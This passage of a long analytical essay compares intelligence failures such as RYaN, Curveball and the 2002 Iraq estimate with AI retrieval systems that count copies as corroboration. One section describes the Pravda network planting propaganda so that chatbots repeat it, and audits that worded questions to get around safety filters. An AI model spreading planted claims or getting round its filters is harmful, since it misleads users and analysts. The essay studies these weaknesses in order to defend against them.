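Miles argues that there was never a near miss. A month before the exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the central decisions about RYaN had not yet been made. East German officers knew the exercise script in advance and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's actual view of the world. Their best spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war. The Politburo's first meeting afterwards dealt only with domestic matters, and Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said later that the exercise had never come to his attention. Miles traces most of the case for a near miss to Gordievsky, whose urgent telegram from Moscow has not been found in any archive.

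The Board's dates weaken one of Miles's arguments. He writes that the Soviet alert ended on November 9, just as the exercise turned to nuclear weapons, and that frightened leaders would not have relaxed at that moment. According to the Board, the flight suspension lasted until November 10. Miles also relies on witnesses who spoke years later, and at least one of them may have changed his story. The Board cites a 1984 report in which General Sergei Akhromeyev called war "imminent", but in 1991 Akhromeyev said that nobody had considered it imminent.

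The National Security Archive has since published a secret speech by Andropov and Politburo-level warnings about the risk of war from NATO's exercises that autumn. It concludes that senior Soviet figures feared a first strike "to varying degrees". These documents make it hard to dismiss the fear as pure propaganda, but they do not show that the leaders considered striking first in November. The Board wrote only that the United States "may have" placed relations on a hair trigger. The KGB's archives remain largely closed, so we still don't know how far the fear went.

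The case for the reporting cycle does not depend on the answer, because Miles also accepts that officers at KGB stations passed on rumors they doubted. The cycle eventually faded as the attack failed to come, several of the leaders who feared it died or lost their posts, and KGB officers stopped taking the program seriously. When the acting London chief raised RYaN with a senior friend in Moscow in January 1985, the friend replied with "a strong Russian expletive".

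### AI text that returns to the record

A similar cycle can start in an AI system when an analyst saves an AI-written summary in the document store. The next search may retrieve that summary as a source, and the model may then write a second summary from it.

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A model answered a question ten times from a set of web pages. The researchers then had it expand one of the answers into an article, replaced one of the original pages with that article, and asked the question again. In other versions, they replaced every page at once, or added the articles to a collection and let a search choose among them. Of 1,528 simulations, 80 percent ended with the model giving essentially the same answer every time. This did not happen in control runs without AI-written articles.

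One question asked for the best streamers on Twitch, a live video site. At first the model named one streamer, xQc, in five of its ten answers. After five rounds it named him in all ten, and another popular streamer had disappeared. Repeated runs of the same question ended with different names, so the final agreement was partly chance. An agency that measured confidence by asking a model the same question ten times would have seen the result rise from 50 to 100 percent without any new evidence, a figure as misleading as RYaN's score of 45.

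The simulations used questions with no single right answer and added no new human-written pages. An intelligence agency receives new raw reports every day, which should slow the process if the search finds them.

*Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) reviews earlier findings that systems searching by numerical similarity rank AI text above human text with the same meaning. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) links this preference to the systems' tendency to overrate text whose words a language model can easily predict. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) traces it to training examples in which relevant passages differed from irrelevant ones in fluency and vocabulary, much as AI text differs from human text. This explanation is more encouraging because developers can change the training, and both remedies the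 paper tested reduced the bias. Until they do, these systems could rank a fluent AI summary above the terse field report it was based on.

Keyword search does not reliably solve the problem. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) notes that keyword search varies in which texts it ranks higher. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) took ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions and gradually added 20 AI-written articles that recombined them. Once all 20 were added, the AI articles made up 67 percent of the collection but about 80 percent of the top ten results, both with keyword search and when a language model did the ranking. The researchers had told the model that wrote the articles to include search terms, which helps explain the result. The articles also contained the correct answer more often than the original pages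 did, which gave some reason to rank them highly.

The accuracy of the final answers stayed between 68 and 71 percent. A manager who checked only accuracy would have missed that most of the evidence now consisted of rewritten copies, which add no corroboration.

Repeated rewriting can also introduce errors. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) passed text through chains of machine translation and found that distortion built up as the chains grew longer. Adding languages or models often made it worse. An intercept faces the same risk, since it may go through a translation, a summary, a briefing and a later summary of that briefing.

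Yu and colleagues suggest screening documents before they enter the search index, partly by recording where their content came from. An agency could label AI text in the same way, but the label disappears if an analyst pastes a paragraph into her own assessment. The agency could also run the search again on raw reports alone. If a judgment had ten supporting documents and now has one, the other nine may only have been repeating it.

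The experiments on AI text also leave out the step that drove RYaN, in which people look for the events predicted in the last assessment. If an AI draft mentions possible missile shipments and the agency then asks its officers about missiles, the next search will find more reports about missiles. Labeling AI text would not reveal this, because people wrote the new reports. The agency would also need to record which question prompted each report.

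## Curveball, 2000 to 2004: one source counted as many

On February 5, 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile biological weapons factories. He referred to four human sources, but nearly all the detail came from one of them, an Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball. Investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no such factories, and in 2004 the CIA concluded that Curveball had made up his story. The National Security Archive notes that the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in 2004, and the presidential Silberman-Robb Commission, in 2005, both found that Powell's claim relied mainly on Curveball.

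### From Germany to Washington

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, began passing on Curveball's claims in early 2000. He spoke a mixture of English and Arabic, which interpreters translated into another European language, presumably German. Officers of Defense HUMINT, the branch of the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that handles human sources, then translated that version back into English. By September 2001 they had issued almost 100 reports. According to these reports, Iraq had built seven mobile production units, one of which had started work as early as 1997.

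A CIA analyst told the Senate committee that the translations had caused misunderstandings, and people still disagree about what Curveball said. Five senior BND officials told Drogin and Goetz, who investigated the case for the *Los Angeles Times*, that he never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else make them. According to the commission, he did claim to have been at the site of a production run in 1998, when an accident killed 12 workers. In December 2003 the Defense HUMINT officer responsible for the reports wrote that Curveball had never said his project produced biological agents. A few weeks later his agency withdrew that statement, and he explained that he had misread some of the reports in haste. On January 24, 2003, twelve days before Powell's speech, the CIA had asked for transcripts of the interviews. Three days later its officers abroad were still trying to get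 them.

Only one American intelligence official, a Defense Department employee on loan to the CIA, met Curveball before the invasion. The official saw Curveball in May 2000 to find out whether he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The result was inconclusive. The BND refused the CIA's later requests to meet him.

Nobody took responsibility for checking whether Curveball was honest. Defense HUMINT saw itself as a "conduit" and left that job to the analysts. But analysts could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically possible. They called him "credible" in that narrow sense, and readers outside the agencies would have taken the word to mean he was trustworthy.

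### Where the doubts stopped

| Date | Doubt | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | The American visitor found Curveball apparently hung over and speaking excellent English, although the BND had said he spoke none. | He told CIA colleagues informally. He put his concerns about the speech in writing on February 4, 2003, the day before Powell gave it. |
| Early 2001 | The BND called Curveball "out of control" and could not find him. | The CIA shared this with its own analysts but not with other agencies. |
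| 2001 | Satellite images showed a wall across the route he said the trailers used. | Analysts set the images aside and speculated that the wall was a temporary Iraqi trick. |
| April 2002 | A second foreign service found some of his behavior typical of fabricators. | CIA analysts knew, but still trusted his technical detail. |
| Autumn 2002 | A BND representative told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be "a fabricator". | The division chief says he told several CIA offices. |
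| December 2002 | One of the division chief's senior officers argued that nobody should rely on Curveball. | A summary for the CIA's deputy director played down her objections. |

The deputy director's assistant called a December meeting to settle how far to trust Curveball. The CIA's leading analyst on Iraqi biological weapons said that Curveball's information was detailed, accurate and confirmed by another source. The operations officer replied that the confirmation showed only that Curveball had been to the places he described, not that he knew of any weapons work there. The analyst, whom the assistant regarded as the "master" of the case, won the argument.

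His summary listed reasons for trusting Curveball. One was that several foreign services had judged him credible, but they were judging the same man's story, so their agreement did not corroborate it. Another was that US contractors had confirmed or replicated the design of the laboratories, to which the summary added "it works". The arms control expert Milton Leitenberg, in *Further Information Regarding US Government Attribution of a Mobile Biological Production Capacity*, traced this claim to a single line of the summary. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he concluded that nobody had built a replica and that the contractors had apparently made only drawings. If he is right, the CIA treated drawings of what Curveball described as evidence for his story.

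The commission could not determine how far up the doubts went. The division chief says he warned the deputy director, John McLaughlin, in person shortly before the speech, and mentioned the problem to the CIA director, George Tenet, by telephone the night before it. McLaughlin does not remember being warned, and Tenet says they did not discuss Curveball. The commission found no evidence that the CIA's leaders passed the doubts to Powell. It also observed that the criticism grew milder as people wrote it down and passed it up to their superiors.

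The division chief had at first thought the BND's warning was "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other sources. The head of CIA operations also said he had not known how much depended on Curveball. So the people who doubted Curveball didn't know how much the agencies relied on him, and their doubts often didn't reach those using his information.

### The fabricator whose report stayed in use

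Three other sources seemed to support Curveball, each in one report. One was a defector whom the Iraqi National Congress, an exile opposition group, had brought to the DIA in February 2002. The officer who questioned him thought someone had coached him and that he was embellishing. In its March report, the DIA nevertheless described him as "considered reliable" and said he had passed a polygraph test.

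In May the DIA issued a notice that his information was unreliable and partly "pure fabrication". But it did not recall the report or attach the notice to it electronically. An analyst who found the report had to remember the notice and recognize that it applied to this source, which was not always obvious from the text. Analysts began using the report again in July. Its information went into the October 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons and then into Powell's speech. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check the speech, but he did not realize that one passage came from this defector.

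The defector's report would have been weak support even if it had been honest, because it described mobile research laboratories, not production plants, and he said he did not know exactly what research they did. Another of the three sources withdrew his story in October 2003, but the DIA had not recalled or corrected his report when the commission investigated. The third source reported fermentation equipment on trucks and railway cars.

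Curveball's story collapsed slowly after the invasion. His former employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret program began there. Travel records confirmed that he was abroad during the 1998 accident. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. The CIA and Defense HUMINT then recalled all his reports. By then, CIA analysts who argued that the agency should admit its mistake had been forced out of their jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*.

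### The arithmetic of false corroboration

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how large this kind of error can be. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a country has mobile laboratories, or odds of 1 to 4. She then receives a report that would be four times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. Under the rule, the odds are multiplied by four and become even, so the probability rises to 50 percent. Each further independent report of the same quality multiplies the odds by four again.

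| Reports | Odds if all are independent | Probability if all are independent | Probability if the rest repeat the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 50% |
| 4 | 64 to 1 | 98% | 50% |

The last column stays at 50 percent because a copy is just as likely to follow a false report as a true one, so it doesn't change the odds. An analyst who mistakes three copies for independent reports will think she has a 1 in 65 chance of being wrong, when the real chance is 1 in 2.

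She will rarely know whether the reports are copies, but even a slight suspicion should change her estimate a lot. Suppose each source would make the claim 80 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false. If she gave a one in ten chance beforehand that all four reports would come from a single source, the probability that the claim is true falls from 98 to 84 percent. If she gave a one in two chance, it falls to 60 percent. The drop is large because four independent sources will all make the same false claim only about once in 600 cases, whereas a single source will make it once in five, and the other three reports will repeat it.

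Curveball's case was a little more complicated, because the other three sources were not copies of him. The CIA later found no sign that the Iraqi National Congress had directed him. But a defector who would tell the same story whether or not it was true also leaves the odds unchanged. So do satellite images of real buildings, if Curveball could have described the buildings either way. His almost 100 reports gave analysts more details to check, but they were not 100 independent pieces of evidence, because all of them were worthless if he was lying about the program.

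### Reports from agents under Moscow's control

Several agents can also amount to one source if the same hostile service controls them. In October 1995 the CIA director, John Deutch, told Congress that the agency had sent senior officials information from Soviet and Russian agents it knew or suspected were controlled by Moscow. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow from 1985 to 1994, had betrayed many of the agency's real agents. The Independent reported that the KGB replaced them with its own, and that some of the replacements' material reached a president in top-secret reports. The material seemed to reveal new Soviet weapons, and the United States may have started arms programs in response.

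One CIA officer sent 16 such reports to senior officials without mentioning that the sources were double agents, according to Time's *The CIA*. He argued that the information was still valuable and accurate. Much of it may have been, since a double agent has to supply some true material to be believed. But the CIA could never be sure which parts were true, and the officials who read the reports did not know they needed to question them.

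Warnings did not always reach the reader. In one case, Air Force officials removed a warning from a summary they sent to Deutch. They valued the report because it supported the case for their $73 billion F-22 fighter program. Deutch later reprimanded seven CIA officers, six of whom had already retired.

Agreement between agents is especially misleading in a case like this. If Moscow writes the stories for four agents, it can make them agree on the main claim and differ in wording and minor details, as real witnesses do. Comparing the texts would then make the agents look more independent than they are.

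### Whether language models count copies

Language models can make the same mistake with copied reports. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four models by showing them false claims about invented people and asking whether each claim was true. Because the people were invented, the reports were almost the only evidence the models had. The study varied how many reports carried the claim, how they were worded, and whether the model learned that they had a common origin.

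| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three differently worded reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Each percentage is the share of false claims that a model accepted. The two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, largely treated copies as confirmation, and the note did not significantly change their results. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually accepted a false claim after a single report, so copies could raise its percentage only slightly. All four models are either small or date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

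Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected in response to the note. A model that learns that three reports are really one should return to the view it held after one report, which here meant accepting 64 percent of the claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of them, and it also rejected true claims that carried the same note. It apparently took the note as a sign that something was wrong. If an agency labels a report "single source", a model could therefore ignore the report altogether, even if it is correct.

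Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim when the three copies were worded differently. This is worrying because an agency that passes on a source's claim will usually reword it. When the copies were identical, the model accepted 76 percent of claims attributed to invented outlets and half of those attributed to Reuters, AP and the BBC. For phi4, switching from invented to real outlets cut acceptance from 90 to 55 percent.

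*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested whether a better source can outweigh repetition. The researchers gave 13 models two tables with conflicting facts and attributed each table to an invented source. Most models trusted government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. But when the social media table appeared twice, all 13 preferred it to the government table.

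The models responded more to the repeated text than to the number of sources. Two copies from the same account moved the probability of an answer by an average of 30 percentage points, compared with 34 for two copies from different accounts. When the researchers named both accounts above a single copy, the shift was only 6 points, and the models kept their preference for the government. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Training one small model further and prompting it about credibility cut the effect by up to 79 percent. The researchers tested only multiple-choice answers without step-by-step reasoning, so models that reason before answering may behave differently.

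*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models followed the same claim more often as its source's stated record of accuracy improved. An apparently credible outside source, such as an expert or several independent sources in agreement, swayed them far more often than the user's own opinion did. Relying on descriptions of sources is sensible if they are right, but the DIA's "considered reliable" would have made a model more likely to believe the fabricator, and the label "credible" would have done the same for Curveball.

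### Planted text and the Pravda network

Russia appears to have tried to exploit this weakness. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that look independent but republish content from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and government agencies, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024 and concluded that its real audience was AI systems (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*).

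The audit tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network, using three styles of question, for 450 answers in total. The chatbots repeated the false story in about 34 percent of answers, debunked it in 48 percent and gave no real answer in 18 percent, according to a copy of the audit in the AI Incident Database.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller effect. Working from Britain and Switzerland in April 2025, they asked four chatbots 13 questions repeatedly and collected 416 answers. Only 5 percent of the answers supported a false claim, with Gemini doing worst at 13.5 percent. Eight percent cited a Pravda site, and only 1 percent cited one in support of a falsehood. The researchers criticized NewsGuard for not publishing all of its questions, for wording some of them to get around safety filters, and for not separating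 answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

The two rates are not directly comparable because the audits used different questions and counting rules. The lower rate is probably closer to what an ordinary user would see. But 13 questions are too few to estimate a general rate reliably, and both audits used chatbots that are now out of date.

Alyukov and colleagues found that citations of Pravda sites appeared almost entirely in answers to narrow questions that mainstream media had not covered. They attribute these citations to "data voids", topics on which good information is scarce, rather than to successful manipulation. Their evidence does not rule out manipulation, however, because someone who wanted to plant a claim would do well to choose a topic that nobody else had covered, and the researchers accept that people can create such voids on purpose.

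The distinction matters less for intelligence agencies, because they have little good information on many of the subjects they ask about. Curveball filled such a gap. UN weapons inspectors had left Iraq in 1998, and the agencies had no reliable reporting on whether Iraq had resumed production. A chatbot that is safe on well-covered news could still fail on an obscure question about a foreign weapons site. Of the 30 answers that cited a Pravda site without endorsing the claim, about a third presented the claim as one side of "conflicting reports". An analyst who read such an answer might think the question was open.

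Planted claims can also reach an analyst through several channels at once. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Pravda content appeared in all three places and that chatbots using it did not disclose the network's links to Russia. An analyst who checked a chatbot's answer against Wikipedia could mistake their agreement for corroboration when both relied on the same Pravda article.

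Developers can remove known propaganda from a language model's training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded the Pravda network and other websites under EU sanctions. This works only for sites already identified, and it does not stop a chatbot from finding a new one when it searches the web.

### What automatic tracing could correct

Continued use of the fabricator's report was the easiest failure to prevent. If every report had carried a permanent code for its source, a computer could have attached the DIA's notice to the report in May 2002 and flagged every draft that cited it, without a language model. The commission found that the agencies still had no electronic record of which sources each assessment or briefing had used, so they could not work out what to correct. The DIA later began reissuing fabricators' reports with the warning attached, and newer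 sourcing rules require more of analysts.

Tracing would also have shown how much depended on Curveball. A system could have listed almost 100 reports from him next to one each from three other sources, with one of those three struck out. When the BND's representative called Curveball a possible fabricator, the CIA division chief could have used the system to find every assessment that used his reports and warn its readers.

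Grouping reports by origin before giving them to a model also reduces its errors. Metales and colleagues inserted true and false claims into 15,084 real news articles and gave the models only one report from each group of suspected copies. Without grouping, phi4 accepted between 57 and 67 percent of the false claims. With grouping, it accepted 9 percent when the reports were straight copies, 14 percent when another model had reworded them, and 34 percent when that model had also added invented details. Grouping also reduced the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 for Llama 3.2.

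Comparing texts is a poor substitute for proper records, though. In the same study, a detector of near-identical wording found 92 percent of lightly edited copies but none of the AI rewrites. At that rate, if an attacker sends out ten lightly edited copies, there is a 57 percent chance that at least one will go undetected and look like a second source. A detector that compared names, dates and figures caught between 81 and 91 percent of the AI rewrites. But it recognized only 17 percent of real articles that shared a source, because journalists, like intelligence officers, usually add material of their own.

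Agencies can tell more easily than news readers when reports share a source, because they often know who supplied a report. An arbitrary code for each source would let them match reports without revealing names. Reports from foreign services would be the main gap in this system. The second service that doubted Curveball was also receiving his information, so his claims could have reached Washington again as an ally's independent report. A shared code would prevent this only if the allies agreed to use it.

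Perfect tracing would have reduced the case to one main source and a few weak ones, but it would not have revealed that Curveball was lying. In the example above, a single source still leaves a 50 percent chance that the laboratories exist. To learn more, someone had to question him or take the wall seriously. Several doubts also never entered any searchable record. The American visitor mentioned his concerns to colleagues, and the BND's representative gave his warning over lunch and said that his service would deny it.

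## The Iraq estimate of 2002: caveats lost on the way to leaders

Several doubts about Curveball never entered a searchable record, but the doubts about Iraq's aluminum tubes were in print almost from the start. In 2001 US intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a strong, export-controlled alloy. The CIA thought they were probably for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium at high speed to concentrate the form used in bombs. A day after the CIA published this view, the Department of Energy, the government's main center of nuclear expertise, issued a paper explaining why it thought the tubes were more likely for ordinary weapons such as rockets. Eighteen months later the tubes had become the chief evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program.

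The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had wanted the tubes for rockets and had ended its nuclear program in 1991. Two inquiries compared what analysts had written at each stage with what leaders and the public read. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) sets the secret and public versions of the estimate side by side. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the Silberman-Robb report, also draws on articles from the President's Daily Brief, which the White House had refused to show the Senate.

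### What the agencies wrote about the tubes

In December 2000 the agencies jointly reported that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps to restart its nuclear program. They had reason to doubt this judgment, because in 1990 they had thought Iraq was unlikely to have a bomb before the late 1990s, and after the Gulf War they discovered a program far larger than they had expected.

The CIA claimed in a paper of April 10, 2001 that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". The Energy Department objected that they were half as wide as the centrifuge Iraq had tested in 1990, and that Iraq's haggling over the price looked more like a normal military purchase. Its analysts could not yet name a weapon that fitted the tubes exactly. By May 9 they had identified one, an 81-millimeter rocket that Iraq made at a factory called Nasser. Iraq had held more than 66,000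 similar tubes in 1996. In August the analysts reported in an eight-page paper that the old and new tubes had the same alloy, diameter and length, and they called centrifuge use "credible but unlikely".

The CIA did not change its mind, and in July 2001 it wrote, incorrectly, that the tubes' dimensions matched a centrifuge design from the 1950s. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the walls were more than three times as thick as in any version of that design, and the tubes more than twice as long. Over the next year the CIA produced at least nine more papers on the tubes without adding new support for its view. Most of them went only to senior officials, so analysts at other agencies had no chance to answer them.

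The CIA took confidence from the National Ground Intelligence Center, the Army's experts on conventional weapons, who thought the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. But the center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's own rocket. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but in early September 2002 the agency refused, saying it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. Its longest paper on the tubes, published that month, called them "compelling evidence" of a renewed enrichment program. Readers learned that "some" in the intelligence agencies preferred the rocket explanation, and that the Army's experts considered it "highly unlikely".

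### Three weeks to write an estimate

On September 9, 2002, a senator asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons within three weeks, though such estimates usually take several months. The drafters took the majority's case on the tubes from the CIA's September paper. The agencies argued over the draft in one long session instead of several rounds, and the committee that often advises on nuclear questions did not meet to discuss the tubes.

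The full text did record the disagreement. The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau each contributed a long dissent on the tubes, and the State bureau also rejected the wider claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, calling the evidence "inadequate to support such a judgment". But the drafters introduced the main claims with phrases such as "most agencies", which gave a misleading picture of the split. Four of the agencies involved weigh evidence from all sources, and they divided evenly on the tubes. The CIA and the DIA believed the tubes were for centrifuges, while Energy and State believed they were for rockets. The majority formed because the NSA and the agency that interprets satellite images, which mainly collect intelligence, sided with the CIA and the DIA.

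The phrase also hid a disagreement about the main evidence, the tubes. Without them, the CIA and the DIA would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its program. The Energy Department dismissed the tubes but reached the same conclusion from other evidence, such as Iraq's attempts to buy magnets. An Energy Department analyst told the WMD Commission that nobody had put political pressure on the department, but that it "did not want to come out before the war" and deny that Iraq was rebuilding its program.

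The estimate's list of confidence levels did not help much. It assigned high confidence to a single sentence saying that Iraq was continuing, and in some areas expanding, its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programs, so a reader could not tell how much of that confidence applied to the nuclear program. The list assigned moderate confidence to the forecast that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon by 2007 to 2009.

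The estimate was 90 pages long, almost twice the usual length, which encouraged officials to read only the key judgments. Those reduced the Energy Department's objection to one sentence in parentheses. A separate summary for the president gave the State bureau's opinion that the evidence showed "at most, a limited Iraqi nuclear reconstitution effort". A hurried reader could easily have mistaken that wording for partial agreement.

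| Version | The tubes | The nuclear program |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department, August 2001 | Probably for rockets; centrifuges "credible but unlikely" | Unclear whether Iraq has begun to rebuild it |
| CIA, September 2002 | "Most likely" for centrifuges; "some" disagree | The tubes are "compelling evidence" of renewed enrichment |
| Estimate, full text | Most agencies say centrifuges; long dissents from Energy and State | Most agencies say Iraq is rebuilding it; State finds the evidence inadequate |
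| Key judgments | Same claim; one sentence on Energy's dissent | Same claim; State's dissent comes at the end |
| Public white paper, October 2002 | "Most intelligence specialists" say centrifuges; "some" say conventional weapons | "Most analysts" say Iraq is rebuilding it; no dissent from State |

### The public white paper

The CIA director published the white paper on October 4, 2002, three days after the estimate and six days before the House of Representatives voted to authorize war. It softened the estimate's wording on the tubes from "compelling evidence" to "of significant concern", but it omitted that the doubters included the government's own nuclear experts. The paper also said that all intelligence experts agreed the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges. This was true but told readers little, because the dispute was about whether Iraq intended to use them that way.

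The white paper dropped more of the caveats about Iraq's other weapons programs. The classified key judgments read "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of several chemical agents, but the white paper omitted "We assess that." It also left out the agencies' admission that they had "little specific information" about Iraq's chemical stockpile, and an Air Force dissent about whether Iraq meant its drones for biological attacks. Someone also added the words "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" to a sentence about biological weapons.

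The official in charge of the white paper told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that it lacked "we judge" and "we assess" because he had told the drafter to avoid the first person. Work on the paper had begun in May, before anyone asked for the estimate. He did not know whether the paper would name an author, and he did not want readers to wonder who "we" were. He also thought the heading "key judgments" made it clear that everything below was a judgment. A 1998 white paper on Iraq shows that he could have avoided "we" without losing the doubt. It used "we" only once, and expressed doubt with "the evidence strongly suggests" and "Iraq probably" instead.

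Officials left out the names of the dissenting agencies for a different reason. They feared that if Iraq learned some US experts believed the rocket explanation, it could use that explanation as a cover story. That concern was real, but it does not justify the omission. The white paper already mentioned conventional weapons, and adding "some of the government's nuclear experts disagree" would have revealed little more to Iraq.

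### Headlines and repetition in the daily brief

The president heard about the tubes before the estimate came out. The CIA told Senate staff that its first assessment of them was an article in the President's Daily Brief. The WMD Commission saw only a limited selection of such articles and did not print them, so they cannot be quoted exactly in the table above. The commission found that the articles often gave no hint of uncertainty, had titles more alarming than the text supported, and dismissed contrary information as a "cover story" without justification. Some attributed a claim to several sources when it rested heavily on one.

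The format made these faults worse, because the articles were short and their headlines left no room to express doubt. In another chapter, the WMD Commission conceded that a short article can present sophisticated analysis, but called this considerably more difficult.

When an official asked a follow-up question, the answer usually went out in the same format, and other officials might read it too. One person's strong interest could thus produce a series of articles that looked to everyone else like a growing body of evidence. Moscow's questions to its KGB stations had a similar effect. Between July 2001 and July 2002, the CIA issued at least ten papers on the tubes that made the same argument.

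The WMD Commission told President Bush in a letter that the headlines and repetition of questionable data in his daily briefs had "overstated the case" that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programs. The White House (2005) later defended itself by citing the commission's other finding, that the intelligence in the briefs was not "markedly different" from what Congress received in the estimate. Both findings can be true, because a series of articles can leave a stronger impression than one long document with the same facts.

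It is unclear how much the president heard about the dispute. The commission found that the CIA told senior officials that agencies disagreed about the tubes. But the CIA director, George Tenet, told the Senate committee that he had not known of the dispute until September 2002, more than a year after it began. Dissents were also omitted after they had been recorded in the estimate. In a "U.S. analysis" of Iraq's declaration to the United Nations, drafted in December 2002, the CIA complained that Iraq had failed to explain the tubes. The analysis reached the president without the views of the Energy and State departments, although the CIA knew them well.

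### Layering

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called it "layering" when analysts built an assessment mainly on earlier judgments, with little new reporting. The committee accepted that analysts often have to do this, but objected that they did not carry the uncertainty of the earlier judgments into the new assessment.

In the committee's clearest example, analysts took the presence of a particular tanker truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. They judged from this that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. They then used that judgment to conclude that Iraq had resumed production and held up to 500 metric tons of chemical agents, much of it added in the past year. The estimate gave readers the 500-ton figure without mentioning the truck.

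Suppose each of these three steps was 70 percent likely to be right if the steps before it were right. The chance that all three were right is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent. An analyst who treats the first two steps as settled will report 70 percent. The 34 percent applies only to this line of reasoning, because Iraq might have had chemical weapons even if the truck had nothing to do with them.

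The CIA's nuclear case had the same structure. If the tubes were for centrifuges, Iraq was rebuilding its program, and if it had started by 2002, it could have a weapon by the end of the decade. The agencies had long estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a bomb, but in 1997 they admitted that they did not know whether that period had begun. The range "2007 to 2009" therefore looked precise, but much of that precision depended on whether the tubes were for centrifuges.

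Analysts could express this kind of doubt. In December 2001 they published a chart that gave a 40 to 60 percent chance that smallpox was part of Iraq's weapons program and described the quality of the information as "poor".

### The British dossier

Britain published its own dossier on September 24, 2002. It handled the tubes more carefully than the Americans did, telling the public that no definitive intelligence linked them to a nuclear program. But it did much worse with the claim, made in Prime Minister Tony Blair's foreword, that Iraq could have some of its weapons ready within 45 minutes of an order to use them.

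The original intelligence was about chemical and biological munitions already with military units, and British analysts understood it to mean short-range battlefield weapons. Neither the dossier nor the secret assessment explained this, whereas the American white paper removed explanations that its classified version had included. Some newspapers reported that Iraq could strike British bases on Cyprus in 45 minutes, which no intelligence supported. Butler's inquiry concluded in 2004 that neither the dossier nor the assessment should have included the 45-minute claim without stating what it referred to. By then, doubts had also arisen about the chain of sources behind the intelligence.

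Butler also found that warnings about how little intelligence lay behind some of the judgments appeared in the secret assessments but not in the dossier. The Iraq Inquiry under Sir John Chilcot, which reported in 2016, concentrated on the foreword, in which Blair had written that the intelligence established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Chilcot concluded that the intelligence had not established this beyond doubt, and that the Joint Intelligence Committee should have told Blair so. Even a dossier that quotes every assessment correctly can mislead if a politician introduces it with more certainty than the analysts expressed.

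### Would better analysis have changed the answer?

In *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that better methods would have made the agencies less certain but would probably not have led them to conclude that Iraq had no banned weapons. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, lied about his programs and obstructed inspectors. Given what anyone knew at the time, the simplest explanation was that he still had something to hide.

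Much of the record supports Jervis. Even the State bureau, which came closest to the truth on the nuclear question, wrote that Iraq "may" have been pursuing a comprehensive nuclear effort. Many analysts told the WMD Commission that they could not see how they could have reached any other conclusion. The commission accepted suspicion of Iraq as a reasonable starting point, but said the agencies should have been "less wrong" and more open about what they did not know.

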